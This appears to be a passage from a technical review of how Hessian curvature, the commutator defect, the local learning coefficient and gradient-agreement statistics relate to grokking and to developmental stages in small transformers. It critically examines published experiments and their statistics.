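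Meterez and colleagues measured such spectra in their 150-million-parameter model, which has a vocabulary of 8,192. At batch sizes of 1 and 64, they found a head of large eigenvalues that ended at a rank near the vocabulary size. Its eigenvectors lay mostly in the unembedding layer, which turns the model's internal state into token scores. Beyond the head, the eigenvalues of G fell roughly as i^(−0.96), where i is the rank, and those of the full Hessian fell roughly as i^(−0.65). The eigenvectors in this tail involved all types of layers.

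The head disappeared at a batch size of 1,024. The team thinks this happened because Adam's rescaling can remove the structure of the unembedding layer when batches are large, but only part of it when they are small. A few extreme eigenvalues, both positive and negative, appeared instead in the weights leading into the feed-forward neurons. The team suspects that these come from neurons that are almost never active, because preconditioned curvature is very large where gradients are tiny.

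Rare tokens can have a similar effect. With β₂ = 0.95, if a token doesn't appear for 200 updates, the preconditioned curvature of its embedding rises about 170-fold, other things being equal. A new outlier in the preconditioned Hessian may therefore come from a neuron or token that has become inactive rather than from a newly learned feature.

Other matrices in language models also have power-law spectra. *On the Spectral Flattening of Quantized Embeddings* (2026) derives a power-law spectrum for the covariance of token embeddings from the power law of token frequencies. *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable* (2026) fits power laws to the eigenvalues ranked 2 to 80 of a Fisher matrix for the model's outputs. These results support the frequency argument only indirectly, because neither matrix is the Hessian with respect to the parameters.

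Most of the loss that training could still remove probably lies outside the head. On a quadratic loss, the removable amount along eigenvector uᵢ is (g·uᵢ)²/(2λᵢ). Meterez and colleagues found that, in the tail of the preconditioned G at the end of training, this amount fell slowly, as about i^(−0.1) to i^(−0.2). If it fell as i^(−0.15) over the first 10 million directions, the first 8,192 would account for about 0.2% of the total.

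The spectra changed little between the middle and the end of training. The earliest was measured 10% of the way through, after about 4,600 updates at a batch size of 64. Aoyama and colleagues' formula predicts that induction heads form after about 1,700 updates, so they had probably formed before the first measurement.

Counting thousands of outliers also takes a long Lanczos run. Meterez and colleagues used 1,200 steps, which required about 750 gigabytes of memory per checkpoint. The isolated outliers that Granziol and Juarev found in Pythia-160M barely changed with 30 times as much text, but they could be only the largest of many more outliers.

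### What an outlier count can say about a transition

Counting outliers works best for XOR, because the network learns to distinguish more groups of examples. Many transitions do not have this form. For example, an induction head improves predictions of tokens already in the vocabulary, so the class-mean argument gives no reason to expect a new outlier when the head forms.

The number of outlying eigenvalues may also not distinguish memorization from generalization, because a network that memorizes random labels must still separate the classes on its training data. Held-out data may help, since Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the overlap between g and Hg was also large on test data, except when the labels were random.

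Outliers can shrink without any loss of ability. Gabdullin kept training a vision transformer after its accuracy had levelled off, and all its eigenvalues moved towards zero while accuracy stayed almost constant. Gur-Ari and colleagues solved a two-class model in which both outliers eventually fall as 1/(ηt), where η is the learning rate and t is the number of steps. At η = 0.1, they are about 0.01 after 1,000 steps and 0.001 after 10,000. With a fixed cutoff of 0.005, the number of outliers counted would fall from two to zero only because the model had become more confident. Comparing each eigenvalue with the bulk avoids this error if the bulk shrinks at the same rate.

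If the number of outlying eigenvalues rises, comparing the new eigenvector with the mean gradients of known groups of examples can help identify its source. A match with the mean gradient of a newly separated cluster would be evidence of a new feature, while an eigenvector concentrated on an inactive neuron would suggest that the optimizer caused the new outlier.

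## Does curvature change before a network groks?

Once a network has memorized its training data, its training accuracy cannot show whether it will later generalize. Grokking is therefore a good test of whether curvature provides information that ordinary training curves lack. In experiments by Yongzhong Xu, a statistic related to curvature rose before test accuracy in most runs that grokked, but it also rose in runs that never grokked, and its timing predicted poorly when grokking would happen.

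### The commutator defect

The statistic, called the commutator defect, measures how much the order of two gradient steps matters. Starting from the current parameters, take a step on mini-batch A and then one on mini-batch B. Return to the start and take the steps in the opposite order. If the two routes end at w_AB and w_BA, the defect is

D = ‖w_AB − w_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖),

where g_A and g_B are the gradients of the two batches at the starting point.

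The step on A changes the gradient on B from g_B to about g_B − ηH_B g_A, where H_B is the Hessian of B's loss. The second step therefore contributes an extra η²H_B g_A. In the opposite order, the extra term is η²H_A g_B. Everything else cancels, which leaves

D ≈ ‖H_B g_A − H_A g_B‖ / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖).

To leading order, the defect compares two Hessian-gradient products and does not depend on the step size. Each pair of batches requires four forward-backward passes and no Hessian-vector products. Xu takes the median over five or nine pairs, so each data point requires 20 or 36 gradient evaluations, compared with 40 for twenty Lanczos steps.

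The defect can be zero in a sharply curved region. In the two-example loss from the first section, ℓ₁ = 20w₁² and ℓ₂ = w₂², the two steps move different parameters, so their order makes no difference and D is zero, although the sharpness is 20.

The defect D can also grow while curvature stays constant. Suppose the loss is 10(w − 0.1)² on batch A and 10(w + 0.1)² on batch B. The curvature is 20 everywhere, and D = 0.2/|w² − 0.01|. As w falls from 1 to 0.11, D rises from 0.2 to 95 because the gradients in the denominator shrink.

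Gradients also tend to shrink as a network fits its training data. Xu's procedure rescales the step when they become too small for 32-bit arithmetic. With cross-entropy loss, curvature shrinks too, which limits how much the smaller gradients raise D. Plotting the numerator and the gradient norms separately would show which causes a rise in D.

### Lead times on three tasks

In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, Xu (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on half of the table for each of six operations modulo 97. The model grokked addition, subtraction, multiplication and a² + b², but never a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab.

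Xu defines the onset as the first measurement at which D exceeds both 20 and ten times its baseline. The baseline is the median of the first three measurements. At a learning rate of 0.001, the onset came before test accuracy reached 90% in all 12 runs that grokked. The lead ranged from 600 to 1,600 steps and averaged 1,117.

The second set of experiments used SCAN, the task of turning commands into actions, and Dyck, in which a network reads a sequence of brackets and predicts the nesting depth at each position. The training sets had 2,048 examples for SCAN and 50 for Dyck. Xu dated grokking to the first of three consecutive evaluations with test accuracy of at least 98%. The onset preceded grokking in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that grokked and in all 15 of the Dyck runs that did. The remaining SCAN run grokked at step 2,500 without a detectable onset.

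For each task, Xu varied the learning rate and fitted the lead as C × t^α, where t is the step at which the network grokked.

| Task | Parameters | Runs in the fit | Exponent α (± standard error) | Lead at the slowest learning rate, as a share of t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular arithmetic | 290,000 | 43 | 1.27 ± 0.03 | 95% |
| SCAN | 1.5 million | 11 | 1.18 ± 0.04 | 97% |
| Dyck | 150,000 | 14 | 1.13 ± 0.10 | 96% |

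An exponent above 1 would mean that slower runs get proportionally more warning. In the slowest SCAN run, for example, the onset came at step 3,000 and grokking at step 115,000.

### How much warning does the onset give?

The SCAN fit is lead = 0.149 × t^1.18, where t is the step at which the network groks. For a run that groks at step 10,000, it gives about 7,800 steps of warning. But when t is above about 39,000, the fitted lead is longer than t. For the run that grokked at step 115,000, the fitted lead is about 140,000 steps. The power law therefore cannot hold for slow runs, where early warning would be most useful.

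The exponent also doesn't show that the onset and grokking are related. Across the 11 SCAN runs, the onset came between steps 700 and 3,000, while grokking came between steps 1,700 and 115,000. If the onset had come at step 1,000 in every run, the same fit would have given an exponent of 1.21 and explained 98.5% of the variance, compared with 99% for the actual onsets. Subtracting a roughly constant number from t is enough to produce an exponent above 1.

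Two SCAN runs with the same settings, including a learning rate of 0.0005, both had their onset at step 1,500, but one grokked at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. An observer could not have predicted from the onset step whether grokking would take another 2,500 steps or another 14,500.

In modular arithmetic at a learning rate of 0.001, such an early onset seems unlikely to simply mark memorization. Xu treats memorization as over by step 500, and in two example runs the onset came at about step 2,000, with grokking at steps 3,100 and 3,600.

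On Dyck at the same learning rate, the onset came at step 200 with all three seeds. The measurements were 100 steps apart, so step 200 is one of the three measurements that set the baseline. The defect therefore rose almost as soon as training began, which is hard to interpret as a sign of approaching generalization. For both Dyck and SCAN, the analysis compares the onset with test accuracy. Finding when training accuracy saturated in the same runs would show whether the onset follows memorization or coincides with it.

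The length of the lead depends heavily on how one defines grokking. When Xu used the first step at which test accuracy reached 95% in a separate analysis, the average lead fell from about 4,700 steps to 800 on Dyck at a learning rate of 0.001, and from about 5,800 to 2,000 on SCAN at 0.0001. In one Dyck run at a learning rate of 0.01, accuracy first reached 98% at step 900, the same step as the onset, but kept oscillating until step 11,900. By the stricter rule, that run's lead was 11,000 steps.

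The lead also varies with weight decay. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained one transformer on modular addition and multiplication together. The average lead was 53% of the time to grokking at a weight decay of 1, 5% at 0.5 and 70% at 0.1. At 0.3 and below, the defect repeatedly jumped to between 100 and 5,000 times its baseline and then collapsed, while its rolling median stayed flat until just before grokking. The onset rule takes the first crossing, so a brief spike can count as an early warning. A rule that required a sustained rise would give much less warning.

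### Runs that rise without grokking

The two arithmetic operations that never grokked are useful controls. Xu found that their defect rose to 30 to 50 times its baseline. In the runs that grokked, the defect eventually rose more than 500-fold, but the two groups' curves overlapped early in training. The defect also grew comparably in networks that were trained without weight decay on operations that normally grok and failed to generalize.

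Xu concludes that the onset is necessary but not sufficient for grokking, though "necessary" may be too strong. The same four operations grokked at all six learning rates, for a total of 72 runs with three seeds per setting, but only 43 grokking runs had a detectable onset. At learning rates of 0.003 and above, the networks grokked in under 1,000 steps, and any onset roughly coincided with grokking.

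Xu reports "no false positives" for SCAN and Dyck because none of the six control runs without weight decay grokked. But a false positive would be a control run in which the defect crossed the threshold and grokking did not follow. Counting such runs would test the claim.

Xu wrote all three studies and has published the code. Xu estimates that reproducing the results on one Apple M-series machine takes about 9 hours for single-task arithmetic and 24 hours for SCAN and Dyck, so an independent replication would need little compute.

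### Does changing the defect change grokking?

To test causation in modular arithmetic, Xu identified 16 main directions in which the attention weights moved during an initial run. In new runs, from step 500 onwards, Xu removed some or all of the gradient component outside those directions. Removing 75% delayed grokking by 600 to 800 steps, and removing all of it prevented grokking in all 12 runs.

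As a control, Xu did the same with 16 random directions. Removing up to 75% of the gradient outside them had almost no effect, but removing all of it again prevented grokking. The partial removals are a weak control because 16 random directions in a space of 290,000 dimensions contain almost none of the gradient. Removing part of the gradient outside them therefore scales nearly the whole gradient by a constant, and Xu trained with a version of Adam, which largely cancels that scaling.

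These interventions restrict how the weights can move regardless of the defect, so they show that the network needs to move outside the 16 directions to generalize, but not that it needs a high defect. When Xu instead pushed the weights along w_AB − w_BA every 50 steps, all 27 runs grokked at about the usual time, even with pushes 500 times the size of a normal gradient step.

The multi-task experiments make it even less clear whether grokking requires the gradient component outside the main directions. With one seed, Xu found that removing between 10% and 25% of this component prevented grokking within 50,000 steps, but removing 50% only delayed it to about step 37,000. In another experiment in the same study, with the same seed, removing 25% only delayed grokking from step 13,900 to step 23,700.

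On SCAN, adding noise at right angles to the gradient led to grokking at about step 8,500, compared with 9,500 to 17,500 for three unmodified runs. Xu reports a speedup of about 32% over the fastest unmodified run, but it is 11% by these step counts. At the same learning rate, the unmodified runs in the main experiment grokked even earlier, between steps 6,500 and 7,200. A single large push along the direction of the defect prevented grokking within the training budget.

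The best evidence that raising the defect can help comes from Dyck, where a single push brought grokking forward from about step 2,900 to step 1,500, earlier than in any of the three unmodified runs at that learning rate. A push of the same size in a random direction would show whether the direction matters or any large disturbance has the same effect.

### Negative curvature

In the multi-task experiments, Xu also measured the Hessian's most negative eigenvalue, using power iteration on −H. The eigenvalue averaged −63 at a weight decay of 1, −36 at 0.5 and −17 at 0.1. The networks grokked after about 13,000, 16,000 and 98,000 steps respectively, so more negative curvature went with faster grokking. Without weight decay, the eigenvalue averaged about −50, but no network grokked.

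Weight decay may explain the pattern in the runs that grokked. It speeds up grokking and also shrinks the weights, which can increase curvature by itself. The correlation across weight decay settings therefore doesn't show that negative curvature helps a network generalize.

Comparing two tasks within the same network avoids this problem. Xu computed the eigenvalue for each task's loss partway through training. With one seed, it was −35.0 for multiplication and −22.8 for addition, and multiplication grokked first. The task with the more negative eigenvalue grokked first with two of the three seeds, but multiplication grokked first with all three, so always guessing multiplication would have done better than using the eigenvalue. The two tasks also grokked only about 200 steps apart on average, in runs of about 13,000 steps.

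### A measure of the whole spectrum

Tracking a single eigenvalue might miss a change that affects many directions. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (Tuci, Korkmaz et al., 2026) proposes the sharpness dimension, which combines all the eigenvalues λᵢ with the learning rate η. One step of gradient descent multiplies the length of a small displacement along the i-th eigenvector by |1 − ηλᵢ|. The logarithm of this factor is negative if the displacement shrinks and positive if it grows, as it does whenever λᵢ is negative.

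The sharpness dimension is found by adding the logarithms, largest first, for as long as the total stays at or above zero. It equals the number of terms added, plus their total divided by the absolute value of the next logarithm. With eigenvalues of 20 and 1 and η = 0.102, the logarithms are 0.039 and −0.108, so the dimension is 1 + 0.039/0.108, or about 1.36. At η = 0.09, both displacements shrink, so both logarithms are negative and the dimension is zero. For mini-batch training, the method averages the logarithms over batches.

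Tuci and colleagues tested the sharpness dimension on small networks that grokked addition modulo 97. Over 100 checkpoints per run, it correlated with the gap between training and test accuracy as strongly as the sharpness or the trace did, or more strongly, and it was more consistent across settings. But they report that the spectrum changed at the same time as the network grokked, so the sharpness dimension may accompany grokking rather than give early warning of it. A correlation across checkpoints also can't show that the measure changes first, because any two quantities that each shift once around the same time will be correlated. Calculating the sharpness dimension exactly requires the whole spectrum, including the many eigenvalues near zero, so it is practical only for small networks.

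### Slingshots

The optimizer might also cause curvature to change before grokking. In 2022, Vimal Thilak and colleagues linked grokking to slingshots, cyclic instabilities of adaptive optimizers such as Adam, seen as repeated spikes in the training loss. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) reports that Thilak's team found grokking almost exclusively near the onset of slingshots and not in runs without them.

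The bursts in the commutator defect at low weight decay might come from the same instability. If so, they should coincide with spikes in the training loss.

Tian and colleagues tested whether slingshots are enough to produce grokking. They first reproduced grokking by training a transformer on half of the table for addition modulo 97. They then changed only which examples were in the training half, so that a + b and b + a were always on the same side of the split. Over ten seeds, validation accuracy stayed low, but the loss spikes still appeared. Slingshots therefore do not guarantee grokking, although they might contribute to it.

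### Misaligned low-loss regions

Tian and colleagues explain the result with low-loss regions. The low-loss region of a dataset is the set of parameter values at which the loss on that dataset is below a chosen threshold. The training and validation data have different low-loss regions, which may overlap. A network groks if it first enters the training region outside the overlap and later moves into the overlap. In the run that grokked, the training loss kept falling after training accuracy reached 100%, from about 0.002 to 0.0002, so the optimizer still had a nonzero gradient to follow.

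In this account, the amount of information in the training data affects how well the regions align and whether the network can learn the task at all. A random half of the addition table contains at least one ordering of about 75% of the number pairs, while the symmetric split covers only 50%. Grokking appeared between 64% and 70% coverage in experiments that varied the size of a random training set, and between 65% and 68% in experiments that fixed the size and varied how many pairs had both orderings on the same side of the split. This agreement is good evidence that coverage matters more than the number of examples, at least for addition.

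The evidence for misalignment is less direct, because nobody can compute the volume of a low-loss region in such a large space. It comes instead from training networks with many combinations of learning rate and weight decay and counting how many memorized and how many generalized. With more data, fewer networks only memorized, as the account predicts, but many other explanations predict the same. Misalignment also comes close to restating the fact that a network can fit its training data without fitting the validation data. It helps explain under what conditions grokking is possible, but not at which step it will happen.

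The run that grokked used no weight decay, like the division run by Power and colleagues described in the first section. One of Xu's 12 arithmetic controls without weight decay also grokked, at step 41,700. Removing weight decay therefore doesn't reliably produce a control that won't grok, and it also changes the size of the weights and hence the curvature.

The symmetric split is a better control than runs without weight decay because the network, the optimizer and the number of training examples stay the same. If the commutator defect rose as early and as far on that split, its rise could not be a signature of grokking. A rise only on the random split would be much stronger evidence that it is a signature than the comparison with runs without weight decay.

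## Does the Hessian detect the developmental stages of transformers?

Grokking has one main event to detect, the jump in test accuracy. Other transformers change several times during training, and curvature might reveal only some of these changes. Hoogland and colleagues used the local learning coefficient (LLC) to divide the training of two small transformers into stages. They also measured the Hessian in one of the models, where the Hessian's trace and top eigenvalues missed three of the four boundaries between stages. The trace did better in a later test on the other model. Interpreting either result requires knowing what the LLC measures and how reliable its estimates are.

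### Degeneracy and the LLC

A minimum w* is degenerate if the loss stays constant along some direction, or rises more slowly than quadratically. To measure this, let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameters whose loss is at most ε above the minimum. As ε shrinks to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the LLC and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. When m is 1, halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ. A lower LLC means that the volume shrinks more slowly, so the minimum is more degenerate.

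Unlike the Hessian, the LLC distinguishes a flat direction from one along which the loss rises slowly. For the loss w₁² + w₂⁴, points with loss below ε have w₁ within about ε^(1/2) of zero and w₂ within about ε^(1/4). The volume of this region is proportional to ε^(3/4), so the LLC is 3/4. If the loss is w₁² alone, w₂ can take any value in the neighbourhood, and the LLC is 1/2. Both losses have the same Hessian at the origin, but dividing ε by 16 shrinks the low-loss volume eightfold for w₁² + w₂⁴ and fourfold for w₁².

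The LLC can also stay the same when the Hessian changes greatly. The losses w₁² and 100w₁² both have an LLC of 1/2, although the second has 100 times the curvature. Smooth, invertible changes of coordinates don't affect the LLC either. In the earlier example, rescaling two weights raised the sharpness from 2 to about 100, but the LLC is 1/2 at both points.

### How the LLC relates to Hessian rank

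Each direction in which the loss rises quadratically contributes 1/2 to the LLC, and each exactly flat direction contributes nothing. The LLC therefore equals half the Hessian's rank if the minimum is non-degenerate, or if its flat directions are exactly flat. If the loss rises more slowly than quadratically along some directions, as w₂⁴ does near zero, the LLC is larger than half the rank.

Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that the Hessian's rank is at most twice the LLC. They change coordinates near the minimum so that the rise in loss becomes ‖u‖² + q(v), where u has one coordinate per nonzero eigenvalue and q has a Hessian of zero at the minimum. Removing q can only enlarge the low-loss region, so it can't raise the LLC. The remaining term, ‖u‖², has an LLC of half the rank.

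Even in a simple network, a drop in the Hessian's rank doesn't always mean that the LLC has dropped. One of their example networks multiplies its input by two matrices with 26 entries in total. At two settings of the weights that compute the same function perfectly, the LLC is 7 at both, but the Hessian has rank 14 at one and 12 at the other.

In most networks, the Hessian's exact rank is not informative. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (Couto, Mourão and colleagues, 2025) studied networks whose weights match those of the "teacher" network that generated their data. The rank behaved like an effective number of parameters when the activation functions were polynomial, but the Hessian always had full rank when the activation was the error function, a smooth S-shaped curve. In Muta and Imaizumi's small networks with smooth activations, the eigenvalues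 decayed too gradually to show where the nonzero ones ended. Measuring rank in practice therefore requires a cutoff below which eigenvalues count as zero.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space of millions of dimensions. The usual estimator, which Edmund Lau and colleagues introduced in 2023, perturbs the weights and records the average rise in loss:

estimated LLC = nβ × (average of L(w) − L(w*)).

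It draws w with probability proportional to exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²). The constant nβ controls how strongly the draws favour low loss, and γ controls how tightly they stay around w*.

We can see why this works by ignoring γ and taking a loss of aw². The average loss over the draws is then 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is 1/2 for any positive a. The same calculation gives 1/4 for aw⁴ and zero for an unused parameter.

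The draws come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes mini-batch gradient steps, adds random noise and pulls the weights back towards w*. For their language model, Hoogland and colleagues ran 20 chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint, or 4,000 gradient evaluations. Measuring all the checkpoints took about 200 GPU-hours, compared with 6 for training the model. They later reduced the compute by running fewer chains.

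The SGLD settings need tuning because the chains escape to better solutions if γ is too small and don't settle within the allotted steps if the noise is too small. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) notes that a constant step size probably biases the estimate by an unknown amount. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, say that no theory guarantees that SGLD converges in this setting. It does recover known LLCs in deep linear networks, but those networks don't have the full range of degeneracy found in others.

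The pull towards w* also makes the estimate depend on curvature. A direction with curvature h contributes

½ × nβh / (nβh + γ).

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland et al., 2024) used nβ = 30 and γ = 200 on the same language model. With these values, a direction with curvature 6.7 contributes 1/4 to the estimate instead of 1/2, and one with curvature 0.067 contributes only about 0.005. On a quadratic loss, the estimate is therefore a soft count of the larger eigenvalues. It still differs greatly from the trace, because a direction with curvature 5,000 adds 5,000 to the trace but at most 1/2 to the estimate.

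### Estimates away from a minimum

The theory defines the LLC only at a minimum, but tracking training requires estimates at checkpoints where the loss is still falling. There, the sampler can move downhill and find a lower average loss than at w*. Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, shows that a pure slope with zero Hessian gives a negative estimate, although a true LLC can't be negative. When γ is large, the estimate is approximately

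(nβ/2γ) × tr(H) − ((nβ)²/γ) × ‖g‖²,

where tr(H) is the trace of the Hessian and g is the gradient. In that regime it combines two simpler statistics and contains no information about higher-order degeneracy.

In five small networks that Cai trained on MNIST digits, the standard estimate averaged −3,161 after one epoch, 253 after 40 and 373 after 100. When Cai reused the same samples but replaced L(w*) with the lowest loss that the sampler found at the end of training, the estimate fell from 4,323 to 503 and then to 91. The choice of reference loss therefore determined whether the networks seemed to grow more or less complex. Widening the neighbourhood eightfold also increased the standard estimate's rise between epochs 40 and 100 from 48 to 417.

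Cai's experiments may exaggerate the problem for the transformers. They used nβ = 10,000, compared with about 22 for Hoogland and colleagues' language model, and the slope term grows with the square of nβ. Hoogland and colleagues obtained stable estimates throughout training when γ was large enough. But a large γ also reduces the estimate to a mixture of trace and slope, so stable estimates aren't necessarily accurate. Wang and colleagues claim only that the estimates probably rank a network's components in the right order.

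### The stages of two small transformers

The idea of dividing training at plateaus in the LLC comes from singular learning theory, a statistical theory of models with degenerate minima. In Bayesian learning from n examples, probability concentrates around the minimum with the lowest value of roughly

nL + λ log n.

Suppose one minimum has a loss of 0.11 and an LLC of 5, and another has a loss of 0.10 and an LLC of 20. Bayesian learning favors the simpler minimum until n reaches about 14,000 and the more accurate one after that, so the LLC jumps. Gradient descent is not Bayesian learning, so this is only an analogy. It also doesn't fully account for the stages in which the LLC fell.

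Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each LLC curve and placed boundaries where its slope against the logarithm of training time was zero or nearly zero. The boundaries depend on checkpoint spacing, the amount of smoothing and the tolerance for a near-zero slope. The team then looked for changes in each model's behaviour and internal structure.

The language model has two attention layers, about 3 million parameters and a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. It trained on about 5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. The other model is the regression transformer from the first section.

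| Model | Steps | Main changes found |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| Language | 900–6,500 | Starts using token positions; learns common sequences of three and four tokens |
| Language | 6,500–8,500 | Heads that attend to the previous token develop |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form, and the model makes better use of its context |
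| Language | 17,000–50,000 | None |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | Learns to predict zero |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to use the context |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; many weights in the final normalization layer fall to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | The collapse of normalization weights spreads to earlier layers |
| Regression | 320,000–500,000 | None |

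The independent evidence is strongest for the first boundary in the language model. Around step 900, the model's predictions came within 0.3 nats of cross-entropy of the best possible match to the statistics of token pairs. Deleting its information about token positions had a negligible effect on its loss until then, but raised the loss afterwards. The induction circuit developed more gradually. Its heads began to work together before step 6,500, while the model's predictions and attention patterns still showed no measurable change.

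The LLC fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, before a bump in the loss. This fall may be an early sign of induction heads, but it isn't specific to them. In a one-layer model, which serves as a control, the LLC also fell before a bump in the loss, between steps 400 and 900, even though a model with one layer can't form the two-layer induction circuit.

In the regression model, the collapsing weights may explain why the LLC fell after step 40,000. If a normalization weight is exactly zero, some of the weights in the next layer no longer affect the output, and each unused weight lowers the LLC by 1/2. This model was trained without weight decay, so explicit regularization did not cause the collapse. But many of the collapsed weights were only close to zero, and Hoogland and colleagues present the link to the LLC as a conjecture.

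When each experiment was repeated with five random seeds, the first four language-model stages and all five regression stages appeared in every run, though the last language-model stage split into further stages in three runs. This shows that the method is repeatable, but every seed went through the same learning process, so the experiments included no matched run in which a transition failed to happen.

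### The Hessian in the regression model

Hoogland and colleagues compared the LLC with the trace and top eigenvalues of the Hessian, using 1,024 sequences per measurement. Both kinds of measure rose at the start of the second stage. Curvature began to fall at about step 20,000, while the LLC kept rising. Both fell after step 40,000, but at about step 120,000 curvature began to rise while the LLC kept falling. By their count, the Hessian measures revealed only one of the four boundaries.

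That boundary is probably the one at step 126,000. The curvature turns at about step 120,000, which is close enough to match because checkpoints were up to about 5,000 steps apart.

The scoring favours the LLC because plateaus in the LLC defined the boundaries. The turn in curvature at step 20,000 counts as a disagreement, although the network's behaviour changed at nearly the same time. By about step 23,000, the network had stopped gaining accuracy from examples beyond the fourth in each sequence, while it kept improving on the earlier ones. If this behaviour had defined the boundaries instead, the Hessian might have detected a transition that the LLC missed.

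The comparison also provides little evidence about what the LLC adds to the loss curve. The boundaries at steps 1,000 and 40,000 are clearly visible in the loss. Those at 126,000 and 320,000 are less obvious there, but the independent evidence for them is also weaker. The weights kept collapsing and performance on large inputs kept worsening across step 126,000, and the main evidence for the boundary at 320,000 is that these changes had ended.

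The learning rate schedule may also account for some of the fall in curvature between steps 20,000 and 120,000. The learning rate rose linearly for the first 250,000 steps and then fell. It grew several-fold between steps 20,000 and 120,000, and a higher learning rate lowers the maximum curvature at which training is stable. The schedule can't easily explain the upturn in curvature at step 120,000, because the learning rate was still rising. Repeating the run at a constant learning rate would separate the effect of the schedule from that of the developmental stages.

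### The Hessian in the language model

This problem doesn't affect the language model, because its learning rate was constant. Wang and colleagues estimated the trace of its Hessian with 50 random vectors and 100 data samples, which takes about 100 gradient evaluations per checkpoint. Their LLC estimates took 800 evaluations, from four chains of 200 steps each.

The Hessian trace appeared to reflect the boundaries at steps 900 and 8,500 but not the one at 6,500. The first two also have the clearest independent evidence, since the model begins using token positions at step 900 and induction heads begin forming at step 8,500. After step 17,000, the trace kept rising while the LLC mostly levelled off. The trace of the Fisher matrix followed a similar but noisier curve.

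The Hessian did much better here than in the regression model, and it took less compute than the LLC. But the evidence is still a comparison by eye of curves from one training run. Wang and colleagues found the LLC curves clearer, especially for individual attention heads, where the Hessian trace was too unstable to show which peaks were real.

Wang and colleagues also tried to measure the Hessian's rank, which in theory should be closer to the LLC. They estimated the sum, over all eigenvalues, of a polynomial that is close to 1 above a cutoff and close to 0 below it. With a fixed cutoff of 500, the curve somewhat resembled the trace but barely changed early in training. With a cutoff of 7% of the largest eigenvalue, it showed no interpretable pattern. Neither version detected the stage boundaries, and they consider the results inconclusive.

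Such a high cutoff makes this a poor test of rank. A direction with a curvature of 400 counted as flat, whereas the LLC estimate would give it almost its full weight. Error in the polynomial could also obscure the signal. If its value near zero were 0.01 instead of 0, roughly 3 million small eigenvalues would add about 30,000 to the count. Each estimate also used only three data samples and one random vector.

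Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, offer a less arbitrary way to choose a cutoff. They rank directions by their effect on the network's outputs, then count how many leading directions are needed to recover its performance to a chosen tolerance. In networks trained to imitate a fixed teacher, the count grew by 10.8 for each added neuron until the networks were as wide as the teacher, and by 1.7 after that. The experiments compared finished networks of different widths, so they don't show whether the count changes at a transition during training.

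One could directly test what the LLC adds by estimating the full Hessian spectrum at each checkpoint and summing ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ) over its eigenvalues h. If this sum reproduced the sampled LLC curve, the Hessian would contain the same information about the stages, and the trace would have missed boundaries only because it weights the largest eigenvalues so heavily. If the curves still differed after correcting for the slope, the likely cause would be higher-order degeneracy or sampling error.

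## Do the gradients of different examples agree or conflict at a transition?

The training loss is an average over examples, so it can level off either because the losses on individual examples have stopped changing or because large improvements on some examples offset deterioration on others. Comparing the gradients of individual examples helps to tell these cases apart. In language models, such offsetting accounts for most of an abrupt slowdown early in training. Researchers have hardly made this comparison for grokking.

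### Stiffness, confusion and coherence

A small gradient step on example i, with learning rate η, changes the loss on example j by about −η gᵢ·gⱼ. If the dot product is positive, the step helps both examples. If it is negative, the step helps i and harms j. Fort, Nowak and colleagues (2019), in *Stiffness*, average this effect over pairs of different examples in two ways:

sign stiffness = average of sign(gᵢ·gⱼ)

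cosine stiffness = average of gᵢ·gⱼ / (‖gᵢ‖‖gⱼ‖)

Sankararaman, De and colleagues (2019) instead look at the worst pair of gradients in *The Impact of Neural Network Overparameterization on Gradient Confusion*. They define gradient confusion as the smallest ζ ≥ 0 for which gᵢ·gⱼ ≥ −ζ for every pair, so it is zero if no two gradients conflict.

Chatterjee and Zielinski (2022), in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*, define coherence as

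α = ‖g‖² / (average of ‖gᵢ‖²),

where g is the mean gradient. This is the drop in loss from one small shared step, divided by the drop if every example could take its own step. It is 1 if all the gradients are identical and 1/m if m gradients are at right angles. Multiplying α by m gives roughly the number of examples, including itself, that an average example helps. Coherence also equals 1/(1 + gradient noise scale), so the two statistics carry the same information.

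Suppose three examples have the gradients (5, 0), (3, 4) and (−3, 4). The dot products are 15 for the first and second, −15 for the first and third, and 7 for the second and third. The mean gradient is (5/3, 8/3).

| Measure | Value | Value if the third gradient doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Sign stiffness | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Cosine stiffness | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Gradient confusion | 15 | 30 |
| Minimum cosine | −0.6 | −0.6 |
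| Coherence α | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| Examples helped, mα | 1.19 | 0.99 |

Pairs of gradients agree slightly on average, although the worst pair conflicts strongly. A small step down the mean gradient still lowers all three losses, so two examples can conflict while both of their losses fall. Doubling one gradient lowers coherence without changing any of the angles between gradients.

Coherence takes the least computation of the three because it needs only two running sums. Stiffness and confusion compare pairs of gradients, and 1,000 examples make 499,500 pairs. *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023) reports that for models above a billion parameters, an 80-gigabyte GPU can hold only a few gradients at once. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) compresses each gradient to 16,384 numbers with a random projection that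 preserves dot products on average.

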